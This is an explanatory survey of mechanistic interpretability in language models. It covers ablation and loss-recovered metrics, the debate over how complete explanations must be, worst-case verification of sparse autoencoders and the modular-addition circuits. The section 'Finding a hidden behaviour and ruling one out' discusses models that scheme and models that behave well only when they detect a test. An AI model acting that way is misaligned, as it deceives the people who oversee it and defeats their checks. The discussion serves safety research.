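# Explanation quality and realism in mechanistic interpretability of language models

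## What a mechanistic explanation is and how it is judged

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the network's internal parts. Much of it concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model starts as a mass of random numbers, which an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts slightly after each of trillions of attempts to predict the next word of a text (Quanta Magazine, *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*). Anyone with access to the finished model can read every number in it and still have little idea why it answers as it does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to recovering a program's source code from its compiled version.

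A mechanistic explanation is an account of what a network's internal parts compute and how they combine to produce its behaviour. Some researchers would settle for a partial account that serves one practical purpose. Others want a complete account, and their programme is called ambitious mechanistic interpretability.

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, hoped that small, checkable statements about a network's parts could serve as an "epistemic foundation". Researchers could test any larger claim about the model by reducing it to these statements, much as mathematicians can in principle reduce a theorem to axioms, though they rarely work that way. The ultimate purpose was safety. People would like to know that a model will never lie to them, which is a claim about everything the model might do, whereas machine learning normally measures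 average behaviour over a sample of data. Olah suggested that researchers could use a complete list of the properties a model represents to check them one by one, and so draw conclusions about all of its behaviour. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and named two obstacles, superposition (explained below) and the size of the models.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors are the start of the residual stream, which runs through the whole model with one vector for each position in the text. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions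 in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

One of a layer's two components is its set of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. If x_i is the stream's vector at position i, a head computes a value v_i = W_V x_i at every position, takes a weighted average of the values at the current and earlier positions, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the stream. The model learns the matrices W_V and W_O in training, and A_ij is how strongly position i attends to position j. Elhage and colleagues point out that A determines where the information comes from while W_V and W_O determine what the head copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

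The other component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding converts the stream into scores for every token in the vocabulary, which become probabilities for the next token. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, has 96 layers.

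A model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training, while its activations are numbers it computes for each input. Training lowers the next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 3 for a probability of 0.05.

The easiest language model to explain is a transformer with no layers. Elhage and colleagues consider one that has only an embedding matrix W_E and an unembedding matrix W_U, so the whole model is the product W_U W_E. It can't use earlier words, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A table of token pairs explains this model completely, but the model is too limited to be useful.

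### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A direction here is a fixed pattern across many numbers, and the more strongly the pattern is present, the more strongly the property is present. A feature might correspond to text in a certain language or to a dog's head in a picture. Although the term is used constantly, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of it.

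Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature each, and so do attention heads. The leading hypothesis about why is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. A feature that is active alone can be identified clearly, but two active at once interfere with each other, so the scheme works well as long as most features are absent most of the time. If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to recover the features before they can explain anything in terms of them. Their most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is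 fundamentally true or merely a useful way of thinking.

Features are the variables of an explanation, and a circuit connects them. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. To find one, they usually pick a task, draw the model as a graph of components, and intervene on the components to see which ones the task depends on. The resulting list of components, such as twenty attention heads, is only half of a mechanistic explanation, because researchers must also say what each component does. This second step is much less routine, and they go back and forth between guesses and custom experiments until they are satisfied.

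### Fidelity, coverage, simplicity and realism

The quality of such an explanation depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the network computes. Researchers test this by intervening on the network, because observation alone misleads too easily. Olah gives the example of an image model with a dog-head detector. The layer just before that detector already has detectors for snouts and fur, which together predict a dog's head very well. A researcher who trains a simple classifier on that earlier layer will therefore appear to find a dog-head detector there, whether or not the layer has one.

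Even an intervention may not fully test a mechanistic explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and comparing the sorted lists will not show the difference. Much published work on circuits reports behavioural faithfulness, which is weaker evidence about mechanism than the word "faithful" suggests.

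Coverage is the share of the network's parts, inputs and behaviour that the explanation accounts for. These shares can differ, so an account of how a model completes one type of sentence may involve a fair number of its attention heads but leave almost all of the model's behaviour unexplained.

Simplicity has to be on the list because without it the other two are trivial to satisfy. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, the entire network is a perfectly faithful and complete account of itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, but only if the compression helps somebody understand. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but no clearer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers want a description of a huge model that is both highly detailed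 and short enough for a person to grasp, which may be impossible. That may be true of the largest models, but the table of word pairs shows that it is not true of every network.

Realism is how closely the model, task and inputs under study resemble those in real-world use of language models. It is a property of the case being studied, not of the explanation. It comes in degrees, and a study can be highly realistic in one respect and much less so in another, as when researchers test a large commercial model only on sentences made from a template.

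### Ablation and loss recovered

Most tests of fidelity use ablation, which replaces an internal activation with another value to see what depends on it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the prompt "the capital of France is", 5 on the same prompt about Italy and 9 on the one about Spain. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0. Mean ablation sets it to 6, its average over the three prompts. On the France prompt, resampling ablation sets it to 5 or 9, its activation on one of the other prompts.

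The three replacements test different claims. Zeroing a neuron can disrupt later layers even when the neuron carried nothing relevant, because those layers may never have received a value of 0 during training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason researchers regard zero ablation as more aggressive, and in its experiments a circuit had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Mean and resampling ablation are gentler because they remove only what varies between prompts. On the prompts about capitals, swapping activations can therefore show which parts carry "France and not Italy", but not which parts determine that the answer should be a city, since that is the same in every prompt.

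*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a random other input. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would run just as well without it. Resampling fits this meaning because it keeps all the usual properties of the component's activations and breaks only the link to the present input. Using the average lacks this advantage, since the neuron in the example averages 6 but never has that value. Redwood Research also built a stricter test on the same idea, called causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation with one that the explanation treats as equivalent and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

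The choice of replacement is one of six that Miller and colleagues identify. Others include whether to ablate a whole component or only its connection to one other component, and whether to do so at every token or only at selected ones. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. When they varied the choices on known circuits, the faithfulness scores changed a lot. Comparing a score of 90% from one paper with 80% from another therefore reveals very little about which circuit is better, unless the ablations match. Researchers have also seen other components change their behaviour and take over the work of an ablated component, which makes that component look less important than it was.

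To put a number on fidelity, researchers often use loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_model)

The score requires three runs of the model on the same text. L_model is the average next-token loss of the intact model. L_ablated is the loss with some part ablated, usually set to zero. L_explained is the loss with that part replaced by the explanation's version of it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures all three on 1,000 held-out passages of 128 tokens each. An explanation that does no better than the ablation scores 0, and one that reproduces the part exactly scores 1.

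In a hypothetical example, the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 8.0 with a layer set to zero, and 3.5 with the explained version of the layer. The explanation scores (8.0 − 3.5) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 0.9, or 90%. If the baseline is mean ablation instead, and this raises the loss only to 5.0, the same explanation with the same remaining error scores (5.0 − 3.5) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 0.75, or 75%. The score is therefore higher when the baseline damages the model more. The remaining error is not small either, because a loss increase of 0.5 means that the model typically gives the right token about 40% less probability than it did when intact.

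The score is also an average, so a substitute that does better than the model on some prompts and worse on others can score 100% without matching it on any of them. Even when errors don't cancel out this way, a score of 99% leaves 1% unaccounted for and doesn't show what is missing. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, therefore treats a good balance between reconstruction and sparsity (few active features at a time) as necessary but not sufficient.

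### The trade-off, and four ways to larger models

So far, the explanations that do best on fidelity, coverage and simplicity are of tiny or specially built models. Explanations of large deployed models cover less, or researchers have tested them less strictly. This gap comes from practical limits rather than from the definitions. A researcher can inspect every weight in a small enough network and sometimes try every possible input, but neither is feasible in a model with billions of parameters.

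Researchers disagree about whether to sacrifice explanation quality or realism. Sharkey and colleagues worry about "streetlight interpretability", the habit of choosing tasks because they are easy to study, and about methods that work on toy models but fail in the settings that matter for safety. The dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* instead argues that researchers should try to establish the field's core hopes before they scale up "mediocre-quality results" to bigger models. The essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability* defends the search for full understanding but admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures its author can think of. The author takes this as a reason to push towards stricter measures step by step, and expects that a fully readable small model would teach researchers how to build a larger one.

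Researchers who want to explain larger models have four options, each with a drawback. They can narrow the task, for example to one type of sentence, but then the explanation doesn't cover the model's other behaviour. They can use a coarser unit of explanation, such as a whole attention head or layer, but then they lose the detail of what happens inside it. They can replace part of the model with a more readable approximation, such as the output of a sparse autoencoder, but this loses some fidelity, and whatever the approximation fails to reproduce ends up in an unexplained error term. Finally, they can train a model from scratch, or retrain an existing one, so that its parts are easier to read, but this loses some realism because the model they explain is no longer the one people use.

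## How complete an explanation would have to be

In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that it means very little for an explanation to recover 90% of a strong language model's loss, because a much weaker model would recover about as much. They were debating Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

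### The argument for 99%

Most of the fall in loss during training comes from things that even small models learn, such as basic grammar. Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, achieves most of the fall in loss between an ablated model and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time of the dialogue. The abilities that make a strong model useful or dangerous therefore account for only a small part of that fall, so an explanation could miss all of them and still get a high score.

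Suppose a strong model has a loss of 2.0, the previous generation 2.1 and a small model 3.3, and that ablation raises the strong model's loss to 8.0. If we score each weaker model as an explanation of the strong one, the small model recovers (8.0 − 3.3) / (8.0 − 2.0) = 78% of the loss, and the previous generation recovers 98.3%. An explanation that recovers 90% has a loss of 8.0 − 0.9 × 6.0 = 2.6, which is much worse than the previous generation's. If the strong model can do something dangerous that its predecessor couldn't, a score of 90% is no reason to think the explanation covers it.

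Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than about 98% of the loss on web text performs no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He measured recovery against a baseline model that predicts words using only how common each word is, or which word tends to follow which. He put the threshold for large models at about 99%, but called this "napkin math" and said he should double-check the numbers. He accepted that a 90% explanation might happen to include some of what is special about GPT-4, but argued that nobody could tell this from the score.

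Nanda asked whether it would help to measure how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation covers instead. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the same number. In the example above, the 90% explanation covers 0.7 of the 1.3 between the small model and the strong one, or 54%, while the previous generation covers 92%. These percentages are lower, but people would still have to decide what percentage is high enough. Nanda's best example at the time was an explanation of a single attention head in GPT-2 small, which recovered 77%, while a more specific version recovered 30–40%.

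### Loss converted into training compute

Greenblatt proposed a different scale. Developers know roughly how a model's loss falls as they use more compute (arithmetic operations) to train it. The last small reductions in loss take by far the most compute. To score an explanation, researchers would put it in place of the model, measure the loss, and look up how much compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. The score is that amount divided by the compute used to train the original model.

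Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the curve is

L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5 × (C / C_strong)^(−0.1)

where C is the training compute, C_strong is the strong model's compute, and 1.5 is a floor that no model can beat because text is partly unpredictable. Solving for compute gives

C / C_strong = (0.5 / (L − 1.5))^10

which leads to these scores:

| Model or explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Share of training compute |
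|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.3 | 78% | 0.0003% |
| 90% explanation | 2.6 | 90% | 0.04% |
| Previous generation | 2.1 | 98.3% | 16% |
| 99% explanation | 2.06 | 99% | 32% |
| 99.9% explanation | 2.006 | 99.9% | 89% |

On this curve, an explanation that recovers 90% of the loss corresponds to less than a two-thousandth of the strong model's training, and one that recovers 99% corresponds to about a third.

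Unlike loss recovered, this score doesn't depend on how much the ablation damages the model, because the second formula doesn't include the ablated model's loss. But it does depend heavily on the assumed curve, and a strong model damaged until its loss is 2.6 may have quite different abilities from an ordinary model with the same loss.

Greenblatt wanted researchers to apply this measure to randomly chosen features of a sparse autoencoder, with explanations in plain English. Random choice matters because researchers otherwise tend to report the parts they managed to explain. He also said he would be very impressed by explanations of arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium that were good enough for the explained model to perform as well as GPT-2 small, the next size down.

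### Nanda's replies

Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but still doubted that an explanation needs to reach anything close to 99%. He argued that average loss doesn't show where two models differ, and he thought much of what matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. A gap of 0.1 in average loss could mean that the stronger model gives every correct token about 10% more probability. It could also mean that the models are equal on 98% of tokens, while on the other 2% the stronger model gives the correct token a probability near 100% and the weaker one gives it 0.7%. Nanda recalled a paper that found something closer to the second pattern, though in models much smaller than GPT-3.5.

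Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, pointed out in the comments that if the difference is concentrated like this, researchers can test their explanations on exactly those tasks, and a lower score may be enough. Greenblatt agreed in principle. GPT-4 solved about 50% of a set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 about 20%, so an explanation that solved 40% would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacked. But he expected that preserving 80% of a model's accuracy on such a task would probably be much harder than recovering 80% of its loss on web text, because small errors can ruin a program.

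Shlegeris suggested an experiment in which researchers would pick a task that a large model does vastly better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and add the explanation to the small model. The explanation would pass if the small model got 80% of the way to the large one's performance. He and Greenblatt expected the attempt to fail. Nanda wasn't very optimistic either, partly because factual knowledge is probably spread over many MLP layers.

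Nanda's other main reply was that ablation damages the model. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, and replacing an activation with its average can upset that scale. One head may also partly cancel another, so ablating the first leaves the second's effect at full strength. Some of the missing loss could therefore come from crude ablations rather than a wrong explanation. Shlegeris didn't see why researchers should assume this when the simpler reading is that the explanation has missed something important. Nanda conceded that it would be very bad if the unexplained half contained a different algorithm.

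Greenblatt was open to a compromise in which researchers retrain the rest of the model around the explanation before they measure the loss. This would repair accidental damage from the ablation. However, the retrained parts could also learn to compensate for mistakes in the explanation, which would make the explanation look better than it is.

A deeper disagreement was about why scores are low. Nanda expected models to be a big stack of boring heuristics that interact in odd ways, and thought reaching 99% would be "wild". He also thought superposition might be causing much of the mess, in which case better tools could clear it up. Shlegeris called this second view coherent but said it needs its own argument, because the results so far would then no longer be the reason for optimism.

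Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind commented that a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model before it recovers 99% of the loss. He guessed that this is because networks really are messy, and he wasn't convinced that useful work requires 99% anyway. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, instead blamed primitive methods and wanted researchers to keep studying whatever an explanation leaves out until they reach 99%. They disagree about whether a short and accurate explanation of a strong model exists at all, which seems to matter more than whether the threshold is 98% or 99%. By the time of his July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda no longer hoped for full reverse-engineering and saw the field as one useful tool among many.

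### Finding a hidden behaviour and ruling one out

The threshold matters most to people who want to show that a model is not scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. Greenblatt thought interpretability could much more easily provide evidence for scheming than against it. Suppose researchers use what they know about a model's internals to construct an input on which the model tries to take over. That input is strong evidence of scheming even if they understand only 5% of the model. To rule out scheming, they would also need to know that it isn't in the other 95%.

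A clean result is weaker evidence when the behaviour is more likely to be in the parts left unexplained. Suppose researchers start with a 10% probability that a model is scheming, then explain 90% of its parts and find no scheming. If scheming would always be in a single part, equally likely to be any of them, and the researchers would certainly recognise it, the probability falls to about 1%. But the parts that do strange things may also be the hardest to explain. If there is an even chance that scheming would be in the unexplained 10%, the probability falls only to about 5%. Shlegeris doubted that there is one threshold at which an explanation becomes good enough, since the evidence for safety depends on how much of the model it covers. Greenblatt guessed that even if the field goes well, its evidence wouldn't shift his odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten.

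The commenter Roger Dearnaley was more hopeful. He suggested that if scheming changes at least 1% of a model's circuits, researchers would only need to look at several hundred chosen at random. The arithmetic is right, since a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing every affected circuit. But the argument assumes that researchers can reliably tell affected circuits from unaffected ones, and that scheming isn't confined to a much smaller part of the model.

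Detection requires a less complete explanation, but there are also more alternatives to interpretability for it. Oliver Habryka, who moderated the dialogue, imagined asking a model an innocuous question and seeing neurons associated with murder and deception become active. He accepted that this would miss most deception. Greenblatt replied that researchers could get the same warning with less work from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, without explaining anything. Nanda agreed that a probe is the obvious first thing to try, though he would trust a feature from a sparse autoencoder somewhat more.

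It is also hard to test whether a method can rule out scheming. The obvious test is to build a scheming model on purpose and see whether researchers catch it, but Shlegeris argued that this could be either too easy or too hard. If the builders may use only simple training methods, the model may be much easier to catch than one that came to scheme by itself. If they may use any method, they can design the model to defeat interpretability tools, including tools that would have caught a natural schemer.

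Even a complete explanation may not be enough. Greenblatt imagined one written as a huge program in which every variable has a clear meaning and every piece makes sense when read alone. He still wouldn't be confident that the pieces couldn't implement scheming together, unless the program also had a very clean overall organisation, which he thought very unlikely. A program with 1,000 pieces has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and reading each piece alone doesn't check how any of these combinations behave. For instance, one piece might detect that the conversation looks like a test, another might predict what the user wants to hear, and a third might select between two styles of answer. Each would have innocent uses, but together they could make the model behave well only when it is being tested.

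The AI Frontiers article argues that this problem is a reason to abandon the bottom-up approach. It recommends that AI researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following single molecules. This may well be a better way to predict or control typical behaviour. It doesn't obviously help rule out rare behaviour, because a high-level description is also a summary and can leave out the exceptions.

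### Gao's two tests

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks the field can make progress without first agreeing on what full understanding is. In his essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, he proposes two ways to measure it.

The first test is for features. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, such as "names of French cities". A person or, more often, another language model then uses only the explanation and the text to predict how active the feature will be at each token. The researchers replace the real activations in the network with these predictions. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. This test is much more demanding than checking that the explanation fits the examples on which the feature is most active, because the predictions must also be accurate on all other text, including the weak activations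 that people tend to ignore.

Gao's second test checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour by applying causal scrubbing, or a successor to it. As in the first test, the model's performance should not drop. Both tests require researchers to commit to a claim before the model runs, so a vague explanation leads to a higher loss.

Every existing method scores zero on the strictest metrics Gao can think of, so researchers use weaker ones for now. His own team, for example, replaced everything outside its circuits with averages, which he describes as weaker than full causal scrubbing. He also wants the field to give more credit for rigour, because a researcher who adopts a stricter metric may do better work and still get a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones.

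These tests don't solve the problem Greenblatt raised. "Without degrading performance" still needs a numerical threshold, and a drop that looks small when measured as loss recovered may be most of the performance difference between two generations of models. The tests also don't specify who should be able to understand an explanation that passes.

### Whether a person could understand it

One commenter on Gao's essay argued that humans cannot fully understand an AI system. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about the system, that person would have to know everything the system has learned about the world, which is more than anyone can remember. A weaker version would let the person look up the relevant parts for each question and take as long as they like. The commenter thought that this fails too, because being certain of an answer requires an argument that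 nothing elsewhere in the system invalidates it, and that argument has to take the whole system into account. Ruling out scheming is difficult for the same reason.

An even weaker version of the goal is to get answers that are much more reliable than those from other methods. The commenter had become less optimistic about this because components can compensate for each other after an ablation and some attention heads counteract the rest. The commenter also questioned whether research with such a modest goal should still be called ambitious, but still liked most of it and wanted it to continue.

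I think the first two steps are right about what one person can hold in mind, but they apply less to what a person can justifiably rely on. Engineers trust large programs that none of them has read in full, partly because other programs check the code. People could trust an explanation of a language model in the same way if it were precise enough for a computer to check.

AI Frontiers bases its objection on compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. The article quotes a similar remark from 2018 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have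 solved that problem long ago.

This is a good argument against explanations that fit in a paragraph, but it isn't clear that anyone needs an explanation that short. A thousandfold compression of a one-terabyte model would still leave a gigabyte of text, or around 170 million words. Nobody could read all of it, but people could search it as they do an encyclopedia.

The article's point about edge cases is harder to answer. A shorter description keeps the general patterns and drops the exceptions, but the risks are often in the exceptions. Greenblatt makes a similar argument about loss. The easy patterns make up most of the score, so a summary can do well on average and still fail on the cases people worry about.

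In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, considers a general form of this scepticism. It holds that the faithful explanation of a system grows with the system's complexity until it is too complex to be useful. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists don't seem discouraged from studying. He grants that current approaches may not deliver the insights the field needs, and takes the objection as a call to find better ones.

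Potts is right that researchers have far better access to a network than biologists have to a cell. They can read every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. But the sceptics' complaint is about the explanation's length, and better access doesn't make it shorter. People also designed only the architecture and the training procedure, while training set the weights. Biology may even be a better argument for partial understanding than for complete understanding, since biologists have learned a lot about cells without fully explaining any of them.

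### What formal verification has shown so far

Researchers replace parts of a language model with more readable networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and approximates its output using a few active features. Researchers normally check these replacements on ordinary text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines how far they can differ from the real layer in the worst case. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that full explanations are impossible.

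The first test, on five families of open models, compared the 20 most active features before and after a text was paraphrased. Overlap was the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For the sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, or eight or nine shared features out of 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two shared features. Other models did better, with 0.62 and 0.33 for the sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In one example, features about cultivating a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on the features would have let a dangerous request through.

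These results don't show that the stand-in is at fault, because the model itself may react differently to the new wording. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. The formal part of the paper therefore compares the stand-in directly with the layer that it replaces. For a transcoder TC and an MLP layer, the requirement is

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

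where H is a continuous set of activations around those of a given sentence and its paraphrases. The notation on the left means the largest difference in any single dimension. A smaller δ means a more faithful stand-in. H contains infinitely many points, so nobody can test them one by one. A verification program instead pushes the whole set through both networks at once and calculates a value of δ that no point in the set can exceed. This value may be too pessimistic, so Ladner and Althoff also search for bad inputs, and the largest difference they find gives a lower limit. The true worst case lies between the two.

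So they prove an upper limit on the error of one stand-in, at one layer, near the sentences they tested. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the limit was typically below 1, and paraphrasing moved the model's own residual stream by about that much. The limits were higher at later layers, arguably too high for the features there to be interpreted meaningfully. The lower limits on the error rose as well, so the verifier's tendency to overestimate error can't fully explain the increase.

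Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with a method that penalises the worst-case error. This lowered the proven limit by about 90%, and the autoencoder used 81% fewer active features. But they could still guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive a paraphrase. They attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which isn't robust to paraphrases either.

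The verification does not cover a whole model. That would require proving, for each block of layers, that every output it can produce falls within the set of inputs verified for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified set was about five times too small. The paper predicts that better verifiers and more robust models will close the gap, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the guarantees for other models also cover only single layers.

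A whole-model proof would show that the stand-in's outputs stay close to the model's on certain inputs, but not that a person can understand the stand-in or that its features combine in harmless ways. Ladner and Althoff add that even a faithful stand-in can be incomplete, because its dictionary may lack an unsafe feature. They suggest that a stand-in probably has too few features if its worst-case error stays large however long researchers train it.

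## Tiny models trained on one task

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation with small networks trained on one task. The best-known example adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

### Adding modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on this task. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, so there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The model trained on 30% of them. It memorised these early but did badly on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

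Numbers modulo 113 start again at 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The model uses this by placing each number on a circle and adding angles. Its embedding turns the number a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113. The frequency k is how many times the wave repeats as a goes from 0 to 113. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If A = w_k a and B = w_k b are the angles of the two numbers, the attention and MLP layers then combine their waves according to a standard identity,

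cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score,

score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))

where α_k is the strength of each wave. A cosine is at its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

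For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1 degrees on the circle and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. The angles add up to 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 degrees after a full turn, which is exactly the angle for 17. The angles also match at the other four frequencies, so all five cosines are 1 for c = 17. The table gives the scores of some other candidates, assuming all five waves have equal strength.

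| Candidate answer | Score from frequency 14 alone | Score from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.6 |

A single wave gives 17 and 25 nearly the same score. With five waves, the highest-scoring wrong answers (33 and, by symmetry, 1) get only about half the score of the right one, because the waves reinforce each other at 17 and mostly cancel elsewhere.

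Several kinds of evidence support this account. The embedding has sizeable components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the model use five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the scores reduce almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto these directions, they found the predicted functions of a+b, which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency. The formula for the scores explains 95% of their variance.

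The ablations are stronger evidence.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

A model that guesses at random has a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. With only those directions, it does slightly better than the intact network. Loss recovered is therefore just above 100%, which passes the 99% threshold that Greenblatt proposed for large models. This also means the formula omits some leftover noise in the network.

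Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study how the model learned. They measured the loss during training with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those frequencies removed. These measurements showed something test accuracy alone would not have: the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new inputs was still poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when the model lost its memorised answers.

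### What later work corrected

The original account describes what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that listing the layer's output for every input is no shorter than running the layer, so it explains nothing about how the layer works. They explain this step in a related transformer that adds modulo 59 and has its attention fixed so that both numbers always count equally. In that model, each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate an integral, which is proportional to cos(w_k(a+b−c)), the term needed to compute the scores. When they tried all inputs, the approximation was off by only 3% to 5%. The best limit on the error that they could prove without trying all inputs was 48% to 70%,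 because they didn't fully understand why the rectangles' errors cancel.

The algorithm also isn't the only one that such networks can learn. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a transformer with fixed attention takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. They call this the pizza algorithm and the original one the clock. The pizza's scores have an extra factor,

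|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a+b−c))

which is close to zero when a and b sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then near the centre and hardly points anywhere. The network gets around this by using several circles. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula 75%. A modest change in the architecture was enough to make the earlier explanation wrong.

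Later papers have disputed how different the two algorithms are. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fits the complete scores of their pizza model better than the pizza formula does, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. Weaker waves at twice the main frequency compensate in just the cases where the pizza algorithm fails. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all follow one abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates that are neighbours on one circle, and only the right answer is in all the sets. They prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later went further in *On the geometry and topology of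 representations*, comparing hundreds of circuits and concluding that fixed and learned attention lead to the same algorithm.

Part of this disagreement is about the level of description, and nobody has settled which level a mechanistic explanation should use. The extra factor in the pizza formula matters a great deal to somebody who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

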